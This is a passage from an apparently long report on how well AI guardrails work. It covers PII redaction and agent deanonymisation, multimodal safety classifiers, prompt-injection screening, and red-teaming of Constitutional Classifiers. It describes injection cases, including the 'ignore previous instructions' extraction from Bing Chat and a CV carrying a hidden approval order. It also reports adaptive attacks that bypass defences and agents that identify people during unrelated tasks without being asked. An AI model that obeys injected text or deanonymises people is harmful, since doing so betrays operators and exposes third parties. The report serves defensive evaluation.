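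*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader benchmark of 13,427 synthetic records, with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. It tests five detectors on 1,000 of the records. The last column covers the types the paper rates most sensitive, including religion, health, criminal records and date of birth.

| Detector | F1, all types | Recall, most sensitive types |
|---|---|---|
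| Presidio | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 77% |

The Privacy Filter, which scored 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, scores about half that on this benchmark. Much of the gap arises because the benchmark's targets include religion and job title, which the filter's eight categories don't cover. The scoring is also stricter than redaction requires, because a detector gets no credit for masking the right words under the wrong label, even though the personal data is still hidden.

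Presidio did worst in all 25 languages. It found only 2% of partial identifiers such as "J. Smith", while Claude found 84%. Presidio also found only 7% of disguised identifiers, but that group includes text that someone has already masked, such as "REDACTED", so the low figure is less worrying. The language models' lead on sensitive types of data may shrink on real text because, as Vats and colleagues point out, synthetic records may state a person's religion or illness unusually clearly.

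### Identifying people from redacted text

Microsoft defines the "entities" that Presidio looks for as text that can directly identify an individual, but much of what identifies people is indirect. A birth date, an occupation and a state of residence may together fit only one person, even though each may fit thousands.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such combinations survive redaction. They generated texts about 100 profiles based on US census survey data, each with one direct identifier and five indirect ones. Twelve redaction tools cleaned the texts, and GPT-4.1 then tried to recover the details. If it recovered a direct identifier, the person counted as re-identified. Otherwise, the researchers estimated from population statistics whether the recovered details gave an attacker more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person.

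When identifiers were written plainly, attackers could still re-identify 41% of people after Presidio redacted the text and 26% after GPT-4.1 did so with a redaction prompt from Anthropic. When identifiers were in non-standard forms, the rates rose to 77% and 58%. When the text only hinted at the details, attackers could re-identify 32% of people before redaction and 28% on average after it. Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose profiles with rare combinations of traits, so the rates for ordinary people would be lower.

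In a smaller comparison across languages, the re-identification rate after redaction with Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. With GPT-4.1, it stayed between 24% and 26%. Krčo and colleagues also varied the number of direct identifiers in each text. The weakest tool missed 33% of identifiers when each text had one, and exposed 94% of people when each text had five, which is reasonably close to the 86% or so expected if misses were independent.

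Language models with web search can name the person behind a redacted text. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created synthetic interviews from the public web pages of 822 real people, so they knew who each interviewee was. On a sample of 143 interviews, they asked twelve configurations of AI models, all but one with web search, to identify the interviewee. Masking the text with Presidio lowered the average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one configuration still named the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio had changed 0.42% of the characters. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and its dates.

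Wen and Li drew the sample behind the 85.3% figure from interviews that at least one configuration had already identified, and everyone in it had a public web presence, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk to the general public. When they searched 1,250 real anonymised interviews published by Anthropic, they found 43 apparent matches (3.4%) but had no list of true identities to confirm them. The risk is probably much higher for people who describe distinctive work. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 scientist interviews from the same collection to specific publications.

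Blocking web search doesn't solve the problem, because three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the 822 people from their training alone. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes work out who someone is during a harmless task, even when no one asks for a name. This is a concern for any company that gives an agent both redacted files and a search tool.

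### What heavier redaction costs

Masking more text helps. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks to find the phrases that gave people away. Masking those phrases changed 2.64% of the characters and cut the attacks' average success rate to 35.1%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it about as much (to 34.2%), but an assistant that reads false details may give false answers.

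Even light redaction can remove information that an assistant needs to answer a question. In OpenAI's demonstration of Privacy Filter, the filter masks a product's launch date in a business email. The date identifies nobody, and an assistant that received the masked email couldn't say when the launch was. On a benchmark of program code, about a quarter of the tokens that the filter masked as secrets weren't secrets. Removing a date of birth can also cause problems for a medical assistant, since doses can depend on age. Replacing the date of birth with an age range would keep most of the useful information.

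There is little direct evidence on how much redaction worsens a model's answers. Krčo and colleagues compared each redacted text with its original using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words. Of the twelve tools, Microsoft's Azure redactor had the lowest re-identification rate, but it also removed many harmless words. They conclude that language models offer a better trade-off. That holds for plainly written identifiers, where GPT-4.1 kept more of the text and its re-identification rate was close to Azure's (26% versus 22%). For non-standard identifiers, the rates were 58% for GPT-4.1 and 33% for Azure, so an operator whose data contains many of them might reasonably accept losing more harmless words. BLEU can't settle the choice, because it doesn't measure whether the lost words mattered to the answer.

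Operators can reduce both kinds of error by training a filter on their own documents. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 on a set of medical and legal questions from 0.545 to 0.962 by using 10% of the available training examples. Part of the gain came from adapting the filter to the set's labels, which mark only the questioner's details as personal data.

### Why redaction is still baseline

Data-protection law gives companies a strong reason to redact, but redaction rarely exempts them from it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Krčo and colleagues summarise it, data is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly. Data that has only lost its direct identifiers is "pseudonymous", and the law still applies to it. Text with reversible placeholders is clearly pseudonymous, because the company holds the table that restores the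 names. OpenAI describes its filter as an aid to data minimisation and says it does not guarantee anonymity or compliance. Redacting prompts and logs does reduce the amount of personal data a company could lose in a breach.

People also agree more readily on what counts as a personal identifier, such as a card number, than on what counts as a harmful prompt. An operator can therefore mark the identifiers in a sample of its own documents, run the filter and count the misses. If the filter misses none of 300 independently sampled identifiers, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. Indirect clues are much harder to count, so the operator learns little from this test about whether someone could still recognise Maria Keller from the rest of her message.

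## Benchmark tests of guardrails for images, audio and video

Someone might send a classmate a photo of a rubbish tip with the caption "You belong here". The caption is friendly on its own and the photo shows only rubbish, but together they are an insult. A text filter and an image filter that check them separately can each correctly pass their part and miss the insult. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious case, in which the text "I want to fly" accompanies a picture of a person standing on a rooftop.

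*MULTI2AV-SAFETY* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) calls this composed harm and distinguishes it from diluted harm, in which at least one part is harmful alone but harmless material surrounds it. Guardrails can also make the opposite mistake, flagging a harmless request because one part sounds alarming alone. For example, a question about killing a guard is harmless if the attached picture is a screenshot from a video game.

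### Designs for mixed media

The simplest design converts everything to text, using speech recognition for audio and a captioning model for pictures, and runs a text filter on the result. This lets the operator keep one filter and one policy. However, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni* that a transcript leaves out tone, urgency and background sounds.

Existing tests make it hard to tell how much that loss matters, because some of their audio is text read aloud by a program. OmniGuard, a guardrail for all four media, had an F1 of 87.8 (out of 100) on one set of this synthetic speech and 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of recorded speech. Toxic clips are a minority in MuTox, which lowers F1, but the gap is still large. Transcribing the synthetic speech would lose almost nothing, so a high score on that speech is little evidence that a guardrail can interpret a hostile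 tone.

Another design runs a separate classifier for each medium and blocks the message if any of them flags it. Each classifier can be small and specialised, but this design misses messages whose parts are harmful only in combination. For video, an operator can run an image classifier on a sample of frames. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested several image guardrails this way, taking 16 evenly spaced frames and flagging the clip if the classifier flagged any of them. False alarms add up, as in a chain of text filters, so a 1% rate per frame can become as much as 16% per clip. The method also ignores the order of events, so it can miss clips that are harmful because of that order.

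Even so, the choice of classifier can matter more than the loss of order. With this method, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 8.2 on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, while GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a guardrail for images and text, scored 76.1. GuardReasoner-Omni, which processes the video as a sequence, scored about 90.

That model and OmniGuard use the most ambitious design, in which one model takes in all the media together and generates an explanation with its verdict.

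### OmniGuard

OmniGuard accepts text, images, video and audio in any combination. Its developers collected more than 210,000 samples from existing safety datasets, each labeled safe or unsafe, with the unsafe ones also labeled by the categories they violated. They gave each sample and its label to a larger model, which generated an explanation of the label. They then fine-tuned two general models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the labeled samples and explanations. OmniGuard returns "safe" or "unsafe", any categories violated, and an explanation.

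This supervised stage was the only training. The developers also trained a version on labels alone to test whether the explanations helped. The explanations raised average F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the medium, which is a modest gain for text that the guardrail has to generate on every request. The larger models also had the answer before they explained it, so an explanation may help a human reviewer without showing how the guardrail reached its verdict.

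The explanations seemed to help more when text was paired with another medium. Training with explanations raised accuracy on all three such benchmarks, while training on labels alone lowered it on two. But every sample in these benchmarks appears to be unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

There is better evidence that training on one medium helps with another. A version trained without video had an F1 of 76.6 on video, compared with 78.9 for versions trained with video. The original model averaged about 66 before any safety training.

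### GuardReasoner-Omni

GuardReasoner-Omni takes a user's request, in text, image, audio or video form, along with the protected model's response, and gives a verdict on each. Jiang and colleagues later reused about half of its 181,000 training samples. Of those they reused, 59% were plain text and under 9% came from audio datasets.

As with OmniGuard, larger models generated the reasoning from the correct labels. Another step checked whether the reasoning was consistent, complete and faithful to the input, and sent faulty reasoning back for revision. The developers discarded samples that still failed after three attempts. In the supervised stage, they fine-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to generate the reasoning before the two verdicts.

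The reinforcement stage used only difficult cases. The developers ran the fine-tuned model eight times on each training sample and kept the samples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For each of these, the model generated a group of answers, and the training favoured answers that scored above the group's average. The score was

reward = format × (accuracy − length penalty).

The format score is 1 if a program can read the answer and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is 0.5 for each correct verdict. The length penalty applies only when both verdicts are correct and the answer has more than 250 tokens. It is 0.4 × tanh((L − 250)/250), where L is the number of tokens, and rises towards 0.4 as the answer gets longer. After subtracting the penalty from the accuracy score, a fully correct answer of 500 tokens gets about 0.70, and a half-correct answer gets 0.5 whatever its length.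 Since a fully correct answer never gets less than 0.6, the model can't gain by shortening its answer if that makes one of the verdicts wrong.

The reinforcement stage mainly made the smaller model faster by cutting its average answer from 278 tokens to 177. It also raised the model's F1 on requests from 85.3 to 86.2.

In the developers' headline results, the smaller model averaged 91.9 on image benchmarks, but nearly half the weight came from SPA-VL, where it scored 99.3. SPA-VL's requests are all harmful by design (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *SafeAtlas-VL*), so that score doesn't reflect false alarms. The model scored between 68.5 and 81.8 on the three sets of images without text. Several collections, including SPA-VL and UCF-Crime, supplied both training and test samples. The three video-only tests contain only 1,369 clips in total.

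### SafeAtlas-VL: images with text

Wang and colleagues covered only images and text, but they tested separately whether guardrails could judge an image alone, a request about an image, and a response to that request. They compared ten existing guardrails with their own, SafeAtlas Guard. The table shows some of these guardrails' F1 scores on the 5,000 cases in the new benchmark, and their average F1 scores on seven tasks from other researchers' datasets.

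| Guardrail | Image alone | Request | Response | Seven outside tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0 | 50.6 | 55.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 25.9 | 61.1 | 74.3 | 45.1 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 50.1 | 45.1 | 43.7 | 56.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 27.2 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 65.7 | 85.9 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 73.5 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 79.7 |

Some guardrails that accept images barely work on an image alone. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught no harmful images, and OmniGuard's developers also found that it labelled every image safe. They attribute this to Meta having designed it to check conversations. Nemotron 3.5 did well on requests and responses but poorly on images alone. An operator who used either model to screen profile pictures would get very little protection.

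SafeAtlas Guard's high scores on requests and responses are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers labeled the requests and responses in both the training set and the benchmark by combining the verdicts of three existing guardrails. Two of these, GuardReasoner-VL-7B and Llama Guard 4, were also among the ten competitors. In a check of 600 cases, the labels, which use five levels of risk, exactly matched the human judgment only 52.5% of the time, though 83.8% were within one level.

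SafeAtlas Guard led the best competitor by 4.1 points on the outside tasks, which are a fairer test. But the researchers set its threshold separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's validation data where available. Operators could do the same if they have labelled examples, but otherwise they should expect a smaller lead.

As with text filters, scores depend on the test set-up. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 63.9 on the VLGuard dataset in this comparison and 40.7 in GuardReasoner-Omni's.

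### Multi2AV-Safety: all four media

Jiang and colleagues tested guardrails for generators that make video with sound. Their benchmark has 11,024 harmful requests, covering all 11 ways to combine two or more of text, image, audio and video. They compared eight existing models with their own guardrail, PerceptGuard. Each model received only the media it supports, without transcripts or captions of the other media.

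The overall recall figures count a request as missed if the guardrail couldn't read any of it. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves those requests out.

| Guardrail | Media it reads | Recall, all requests | Recall, requests at least partly readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch-8B | Video, text | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Text | 32.1% | 52.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Text, images | 33.9% | 38.4% |
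| Qwen3Guard-4B | Text | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| Shieldstral-3B | Text, images | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| SingGuard-4B | Text, images | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | All four | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | All four | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| PerceptGuard | All four | 86.1% | 86.1% |

Much of the text filters' apparent weakness comes from requests that contained no text. They would probably do better than the overall figures suggest if an operator transcribed the audio first. Guardrails that accept more types of media aren't necessarily better at detecting harmful requests. On requests that combined text with an image, SingGuard caught 96% and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 71%.

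GuardReasoner-Omni caught 86% of openly harmful requests but only 52% of those that split a harmful event into a sequence of individually harmless parts. Detection also fell as Jiang and colleagues added harmless media around one fixed harmful part in 100 sets of requests. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73 of the 100 with one harmless addition and 56 with three, while Qwen3-Omni, a general model, caught 79 and 60, respectively.

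The researchers also ran the three models that read all four media on 550 harmless combinations. GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 24.0%, Qwen3-Omni 10.2% and PerceptGuard 8.5%. GuardReasoner-Omni's higher recall than Qwen3-Omni may come partly from a tendency to flag more content, harmful or not. On 428 harmless image-and-text pairs designed to look alarming, false-positive rates were much higher, ranging from 42.5% for PerceptGuard to 78.3% for Nemotron 3.5.

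PerceptGuard's training includes rules about how the risk score of a whole request should relate to the scores of its parts. If harmless parts combine into something harmful, the whole should score at least 0.2 above the riskiest part. If one part is harmful, adding harmless parts should lower the score by no more than 0.05. If the parts and the whole are all harmless, combining them should raise the score by no more than 0.05. These rules can't replace ordinary labels, because scores can satisfy them and still be too low. For example, if harmless parts score 0.02 and the harmful whole scores 0.22, the first rule is satisfied, but the guardrail misses the harm because its threshold is 0.5.

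PerceptGuard had an advantage over its competitors because its training data included 836 examples made with the same attack methods as part of the benchmark, although the researchers kept the scenarios and exact templates separate. Exposure to those examples probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since a version trained on plain safety labels reached only 71.4%. An independent test with unfamiliar attacks would still be much better evidence.

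The study also offers limited evidence from Seedance2, a commercial video service with its own safeguards. The service returned no video for 3,804 of the requests, but 3,750 others produced the intended harmful video. The requests were deliberate attacks, so the results don't indicate how often the service refuses ordinary customers.

Checking the finished video may not catch harmful content that an input check misses. Jiang and colleagues had three general-purpose AI models judge 32,592 generated videos, and by majority vote the models rated 49% harmful. Human experts, who knew what each attacker had intended, rated 76% harmful.

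### Speech and video in progress

A guardrail can check an uploaded clip before anyone sees it, but for a voice assistant or live stream it has to decide before the content ends. Guardrails usually do this by checking short windows, as some output filters do with chunks of text. If each window lasts w seconds and the check takes p seconds, the delay can reach w + p seconds. If the system plays the content immediately, the audience can be exposed to harm for that long.

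OmniGuard's developers acknowledge that generated explanations make p longer. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, GuardReasoner-Omni's average answer of 177 tokens would take about 1.8 seconds to generate, on top of the time to process the media. With five-second windows, the total would be nearly seven seconds, far too long for a spoken conversation. PerceptGuard avoids much of this delay by computing a score in one pass and generating an explanation only on request.

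Shorter windows reduce the delay but remove context. If a harmful event is split into harmless fragments, a check that receives one fragment at a time has nothing to flag. Sampling frames also discards content. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers trained it on one frame per second, so a scene shorter than a second can fall between two frames.

### Which parts are already baseline

Single-image moderation can reasonably count as a baseline guardrail for any product that accepts or generates pictures. Several open models can do it, and an operator can run one at the same points as a text filter. But the operator should test the model on images without text, since some guardrails for conversations fail on them.

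Ordinary developers can also transcribe speech and filter the transcript, because both steps use common components. Sampling frames from uploaded video is a sensible minimum, though it will miss harm that depends on the order of events.

Judging several media together is still frontier work. In the one outside test described here, GuardReasoner-Omni missed more than a quarter of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Live audio and video also require quick decisions, which makes them a poor fit for guardrails that write long explanations. Until joint checks improve, an operator can reduce the risk by accepting only the media a product needs. For example, a support assistant may need screenshots to diagnose a fault but can probably do without video and sound.

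## Attack tests of prompt-injection screening

Most filters look for content that is harmful or private in itself, but a prompt injection may be neither. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary request from an account holder but a dangerous one in a stranger's email. A prompt-injection screen therefore has to determine whether a text would change what the model does, and often also who wrote it.

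### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the attack. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. He told it to ignore previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts malicious text somewhere the system will read it, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see it. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* distinguishes direct attacks, which users make through their own prompts, from indirect attacks, which third parties make through documents and emails. Indirect injection is usually more serious for agents because the attacker can use whatever access the victim gave the system.

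*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

The article compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the application joins its instructions and the CV into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. A label such as "the CV starts here" only adds more tokens. Training can make a model more likely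 to follow the operator's instructions than the CV's, but it can't guarantee that. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

### Four kinds of screen

The simplest screen is a list of known attack phrases. David C advises caution with these lists, because attackers can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways.

Other screens are trained detectors. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small open classifier that developers can run themselves, while Microsoft offers Prompt Shields as a service on Azure. Prompt Shields has separate controls for user prompts and documents, which is useful because an instruction to delete a file is normal in a user's message but suspicious in an invoice.

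A third approach marks untrusted text instead of trying to detect attacks in it. Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, rewrites each document in base-64, an encoding that represents data with 64 plain characters, and configures the model to treat that content as less trustworthy than the prompts. Encoding makes the document longer, which can raise costs or push a large file over the size limit. Microsoft also warns that the model's responses sometimes mention the encoding when nobody asked about it. Turning on Prompt Shields doesn't automatically enable spotlighting, which is off by default.

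The last kind is an activation probe, which reads the protected model's internal numbers.

### Fixed sets of known attacks

The easiest way to test a screen is to run it on a collection of known attacks, but the result depends heavily on how those attacks are worded. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern lists in his own open-source tool, prompt-shield. They caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public dataset that consists mostly of blunt orders to override instructions, but only 1 of 60 from deepset, another public dataset that consists mostly of paraphrases.

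Munirathinam then grouped the results from three academic benchmarks by type of attack. The patterns caught about 92% of explicit overrides and 99% of attempts to steal data, but only about 37% of subtle indirect injections, which look like ordinary task requests and contain no telltale words.

Fixed sets can also measure false alarms, though many don't. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. Some came from public collections of conversations and instructions, and others were written for the test. Shire and Kim also reformatted some by wrapping them in program data, padding them with other text, or adding a heading that resembles a system prompt. The table shows some of the detectors they tested.

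| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Harmless security-related prompts flagged | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.07 | 23% | not reported |
| DeBERTa, trained by Shire and Kim | 0.99 | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 0.90 | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.54 | 15% | 33% |

The DeBERTa model had an advantage on the ordinary test, which came from the same sources as its training data, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts drawn only from the public collections. Relative to the attacks they caught, the keyword rules did even worse, flagging 23% of the harmless security prompts but only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

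These prompts are deliberately difficult, like the safe prompts in XSTest, so the rates would be lower for ordinary users. Some of the reformatted prompts are also debatable, since a heading that imitates a system prompt might reasonably look suspicious.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one training run, the DeBERTa model gave 32% of the harmless security prompts a score of at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would still flag them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts.

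Adding harmless security prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the test, but many remained on the public ones. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten all the harmless training examples, so the detectors may have partly learned to treat that model's style as harmless. This could explain only some of the false alarms, because ProtectAI's detector and the keyword rules also flagged more than a fifth of the security prompts.

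The three detectors also caught 96% to 99% of attacks disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. However, the training data contained the same tricks, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors would handle new ones.

### Datasets held out of training

A stricter test uses attacks from a source the detector was not trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gathered 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests and jailbreaks as well as injections. He trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

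He measured the results with AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A probe on a Llama model had an AUC of 0.996 on test cases from familiar datasets and 0.912 on those from unfamiliar datasets. It therefore ranked an attack below a harmless prompt 0.4% of the time on familiar datasets and 8.8% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

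One likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that recognised the format of the Enron emails, for example, could label them all harmless without learning anything about injection. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that looked most like shortcuts hardly changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the drop. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none eliminated it.

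Results for a single dataset could vary even more. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool results, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks when it ran on Llama and none when it ran on a small Qwen model. An operator can't assume a probe design that works on one model will work on another.

Fomin also ran several released detectors on the same collection. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. ProtectAI's detector caught about 8% with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. A detector from deepset caught 99.8% of attacks overall but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which makes it useless as a filter. Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate was far lower here than in Shire and Kim's test because most of the harmless prompts in this collection had nothing to do with security.

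Asking a general language model to judge each prompt was unreliable in another way. The same Llama model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on how Fomin worded the request. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) later applied the same kind of test to probes on three open models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 13 datasets. David and Fomin also added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC by 3.8 points out of 100 on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen.

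AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator can only use those that flag few harmless prompts. The table shows recall with the added instruction when the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Held-out dataset | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (injections) | 30.5% | 4.4% | 21.7% |
| jayavibhav (injections) | 30.5% | 24.0% | 26.8% |
| mosscap (injections that try to extract a password) | 31.6% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
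| AdvBench (openly harmful requests) | 94.4% | 77.3% | 83.7% |

The probes caught most openly harmful requests but missed at least two thirds of the injections in every case. On mosscap, the Gemma probe had an AUC of 91.6 out of 100 but caught fewer than 4% of the attacks. Most of the attacks scored higher than a typical harmless prompt but below the detection threshold, which was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Even that false-positive rate would be too high for many products.

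David and Fomin caution that recall at a single threshold is a noisy measure. Still, the added instruction raised recall on average over all nine datasets with malicious prompts, from about 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma. They tested only single chat messages, so the results provide little evidence about injections in documents or tool results.

*Prompted to Discriminate* ranks attacks against a shared pool of harmless prompts, which avoids the problem that a threshold that works on one dataset may not work on another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that tests for this problem by setting one threshold at a low false-positive rate and checking whether it still works on datasets left out of training. This is closer to an operator's position, since operators have to choose a threshold before attacks arrive.

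### Combining independent signals

If detectors make different mistakes, one may catch an attack that another misses. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. For this reason, Munirathinam proposes seven detection methods borrowed from other fields in a paper that first appeared in April 2026, and has built four of them.

One method compares a prompt with known attacks, allowing for synonyms and extra words. It adapts a technique that biologists use to compare protein sequences despite mutations. Adding this method to the pattern lists raised the number of attacks caught in the deepset dataset from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no false alarms on the dataset's 56 harmless prompts. On a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain typical attack words, it raised false alarms from 3 to 13.

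Another method checks for sudden changes in writing style, on the theory that an injected passage has a different author from the rest of the document. It skips texts shorter than 100 tokens because they contain too little evidence of style.

Munirathinam then tried to defeat each method. He rewrote 20 attacks with synonyms missing from the first method's list, and its detections fell from 19 to 0. He shortened another 20 attacks to below 100 tokens, and the style detector's detections fell from 20 to 0. The whole tool still blocked all 20 of the short attacks.

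That last result is weaker support for combining signals than it appears, because the tool's trained classifier flagged all 20 attacks by itself. With the classifier switched off, the other detectors still caught 14, which is better evidence for combining signals. But Munirathinam designed these attacks to evade only the style detector, and an attacker who knew about the whole tool would try to evade the classifier too.

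A more realistic test used 50 new business documents, 30 of them containing reworded injections. The style detector, which had helped the tool score perfectly on Munirathinam's earlier synthetic documents, caught none of the new injections by itself. The combined tool, again without the classifier, caught 22 of the 30. Its F1 of 0.815 implies that it also flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The samples are small and Munirathinam was testing his own product, but the combination clearly did better than the style detector alone.

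### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack to get past it. Held-out datasets don't test for this, as Fomin acknowledges, because their attacks weren't written to evade his detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. They argue that a fixed test set is especially misleading in security, because real attackers will always produce attacks outside it.

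Even an attacker who learns nothing can succeed through persistence. Suppose a screen stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The probability that it stops all of n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a screen stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts. If the screen stopped 99.9% of attempts, the chance would be about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

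Real attempts aren't independent. If a detector always gives the same text the same score, sending that text 100 times gives an attacker no better chance than sending it once. But an attacker who changes the text after each failure may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. The model may also ignore an injection that gets past the screen.

An operator can make repeated attempts harder by looking at a sender's history. Munirathinam built a tracker that counts prompts scoring just below the blocking threshold. In his test, the threshold was 0.7 and one source sent ten prompts that each scored 0.65. The tracker then lowered the threshold for that source, and the tool blocked its eleventh prompt, which scored 0.63. A prompt with the same score from another source still passed.

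This won't stop an attacker who uses many accounts, or one who downloads an open detector such as Prompt Guard 2 and tests attacks on it privately. The operator would see only the attack that had already worked in those tests.

### Screening and limits on permissions

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say detectors are fairly easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They call them a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence. Microsoft makes a similarly modest claim for spotlighting, saying it "helps prevent" a model from carrying out commands found in documents.

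David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should assume some risk will remain and limit the damage. He recommends relying mainly on non-AI rules that restrict what the system can do, because an attacker who controls the model can use any tool the model can use. He endorses the principle that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading email from a stranger could then use only the tools its operator would give a stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

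These positions are compatible. David C accepts techniques that make injection harder and mainly objects to products that claim to stop it. The practical disagreement is over what to do with text that has passed the screen. If a team treats that text as safe and gives the model full access to its tools, the security of the whole system depends on the detector. The evidence from held-out and adaptive tests is strongly against trusting the detector this much.

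Permission limits can also make a system much less useful, as when an email assistant can't send messages or open files after reading a stranger's email. And limits on tools wouldn't protect the recruiter, because the attacker only wants a better score and the system must be able to score CVs. A person would have to check the scores, or the recruiter could use them only to decide which CVs to read first. David C also recommends logging tool calls and watching for failed ones, since attackers often need several attempts to refine an attack.

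Prompt-injection screening is expected almost everywhere, despite weak evidence that it withstands determined attackers. This is probably partly because a team can add a detector without changing what its product does, while restricting permissions usually means giving up features. A detector is still worth adding if it blocks casual attacks without too many false alarms. But an AI shop assistant that handles refunds also needs a rule that limits them to the customer's own orders, because that rule works however an attacker words the request.

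## Red-teaming of classifiers that read the whole exchange

Limits on what a system may do can't help when the harm is in the answer itself, as when someone asks a model how to make a chemical weapon. The developer must then rely much more on classifiers, and benchmarks are weak evidence of how well classifiers withstand a determined attacker. Anthropic has therefore paid people to attack its series of guardrails, called Constitutional Classifiers, and has published the results in some detail.

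### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

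The developers gave these rules to a model that had no training in refusing requests. It generated requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers translated and reworded these examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model generate new attacks. They also added large sets of harmless requests. They could cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating a new training set.

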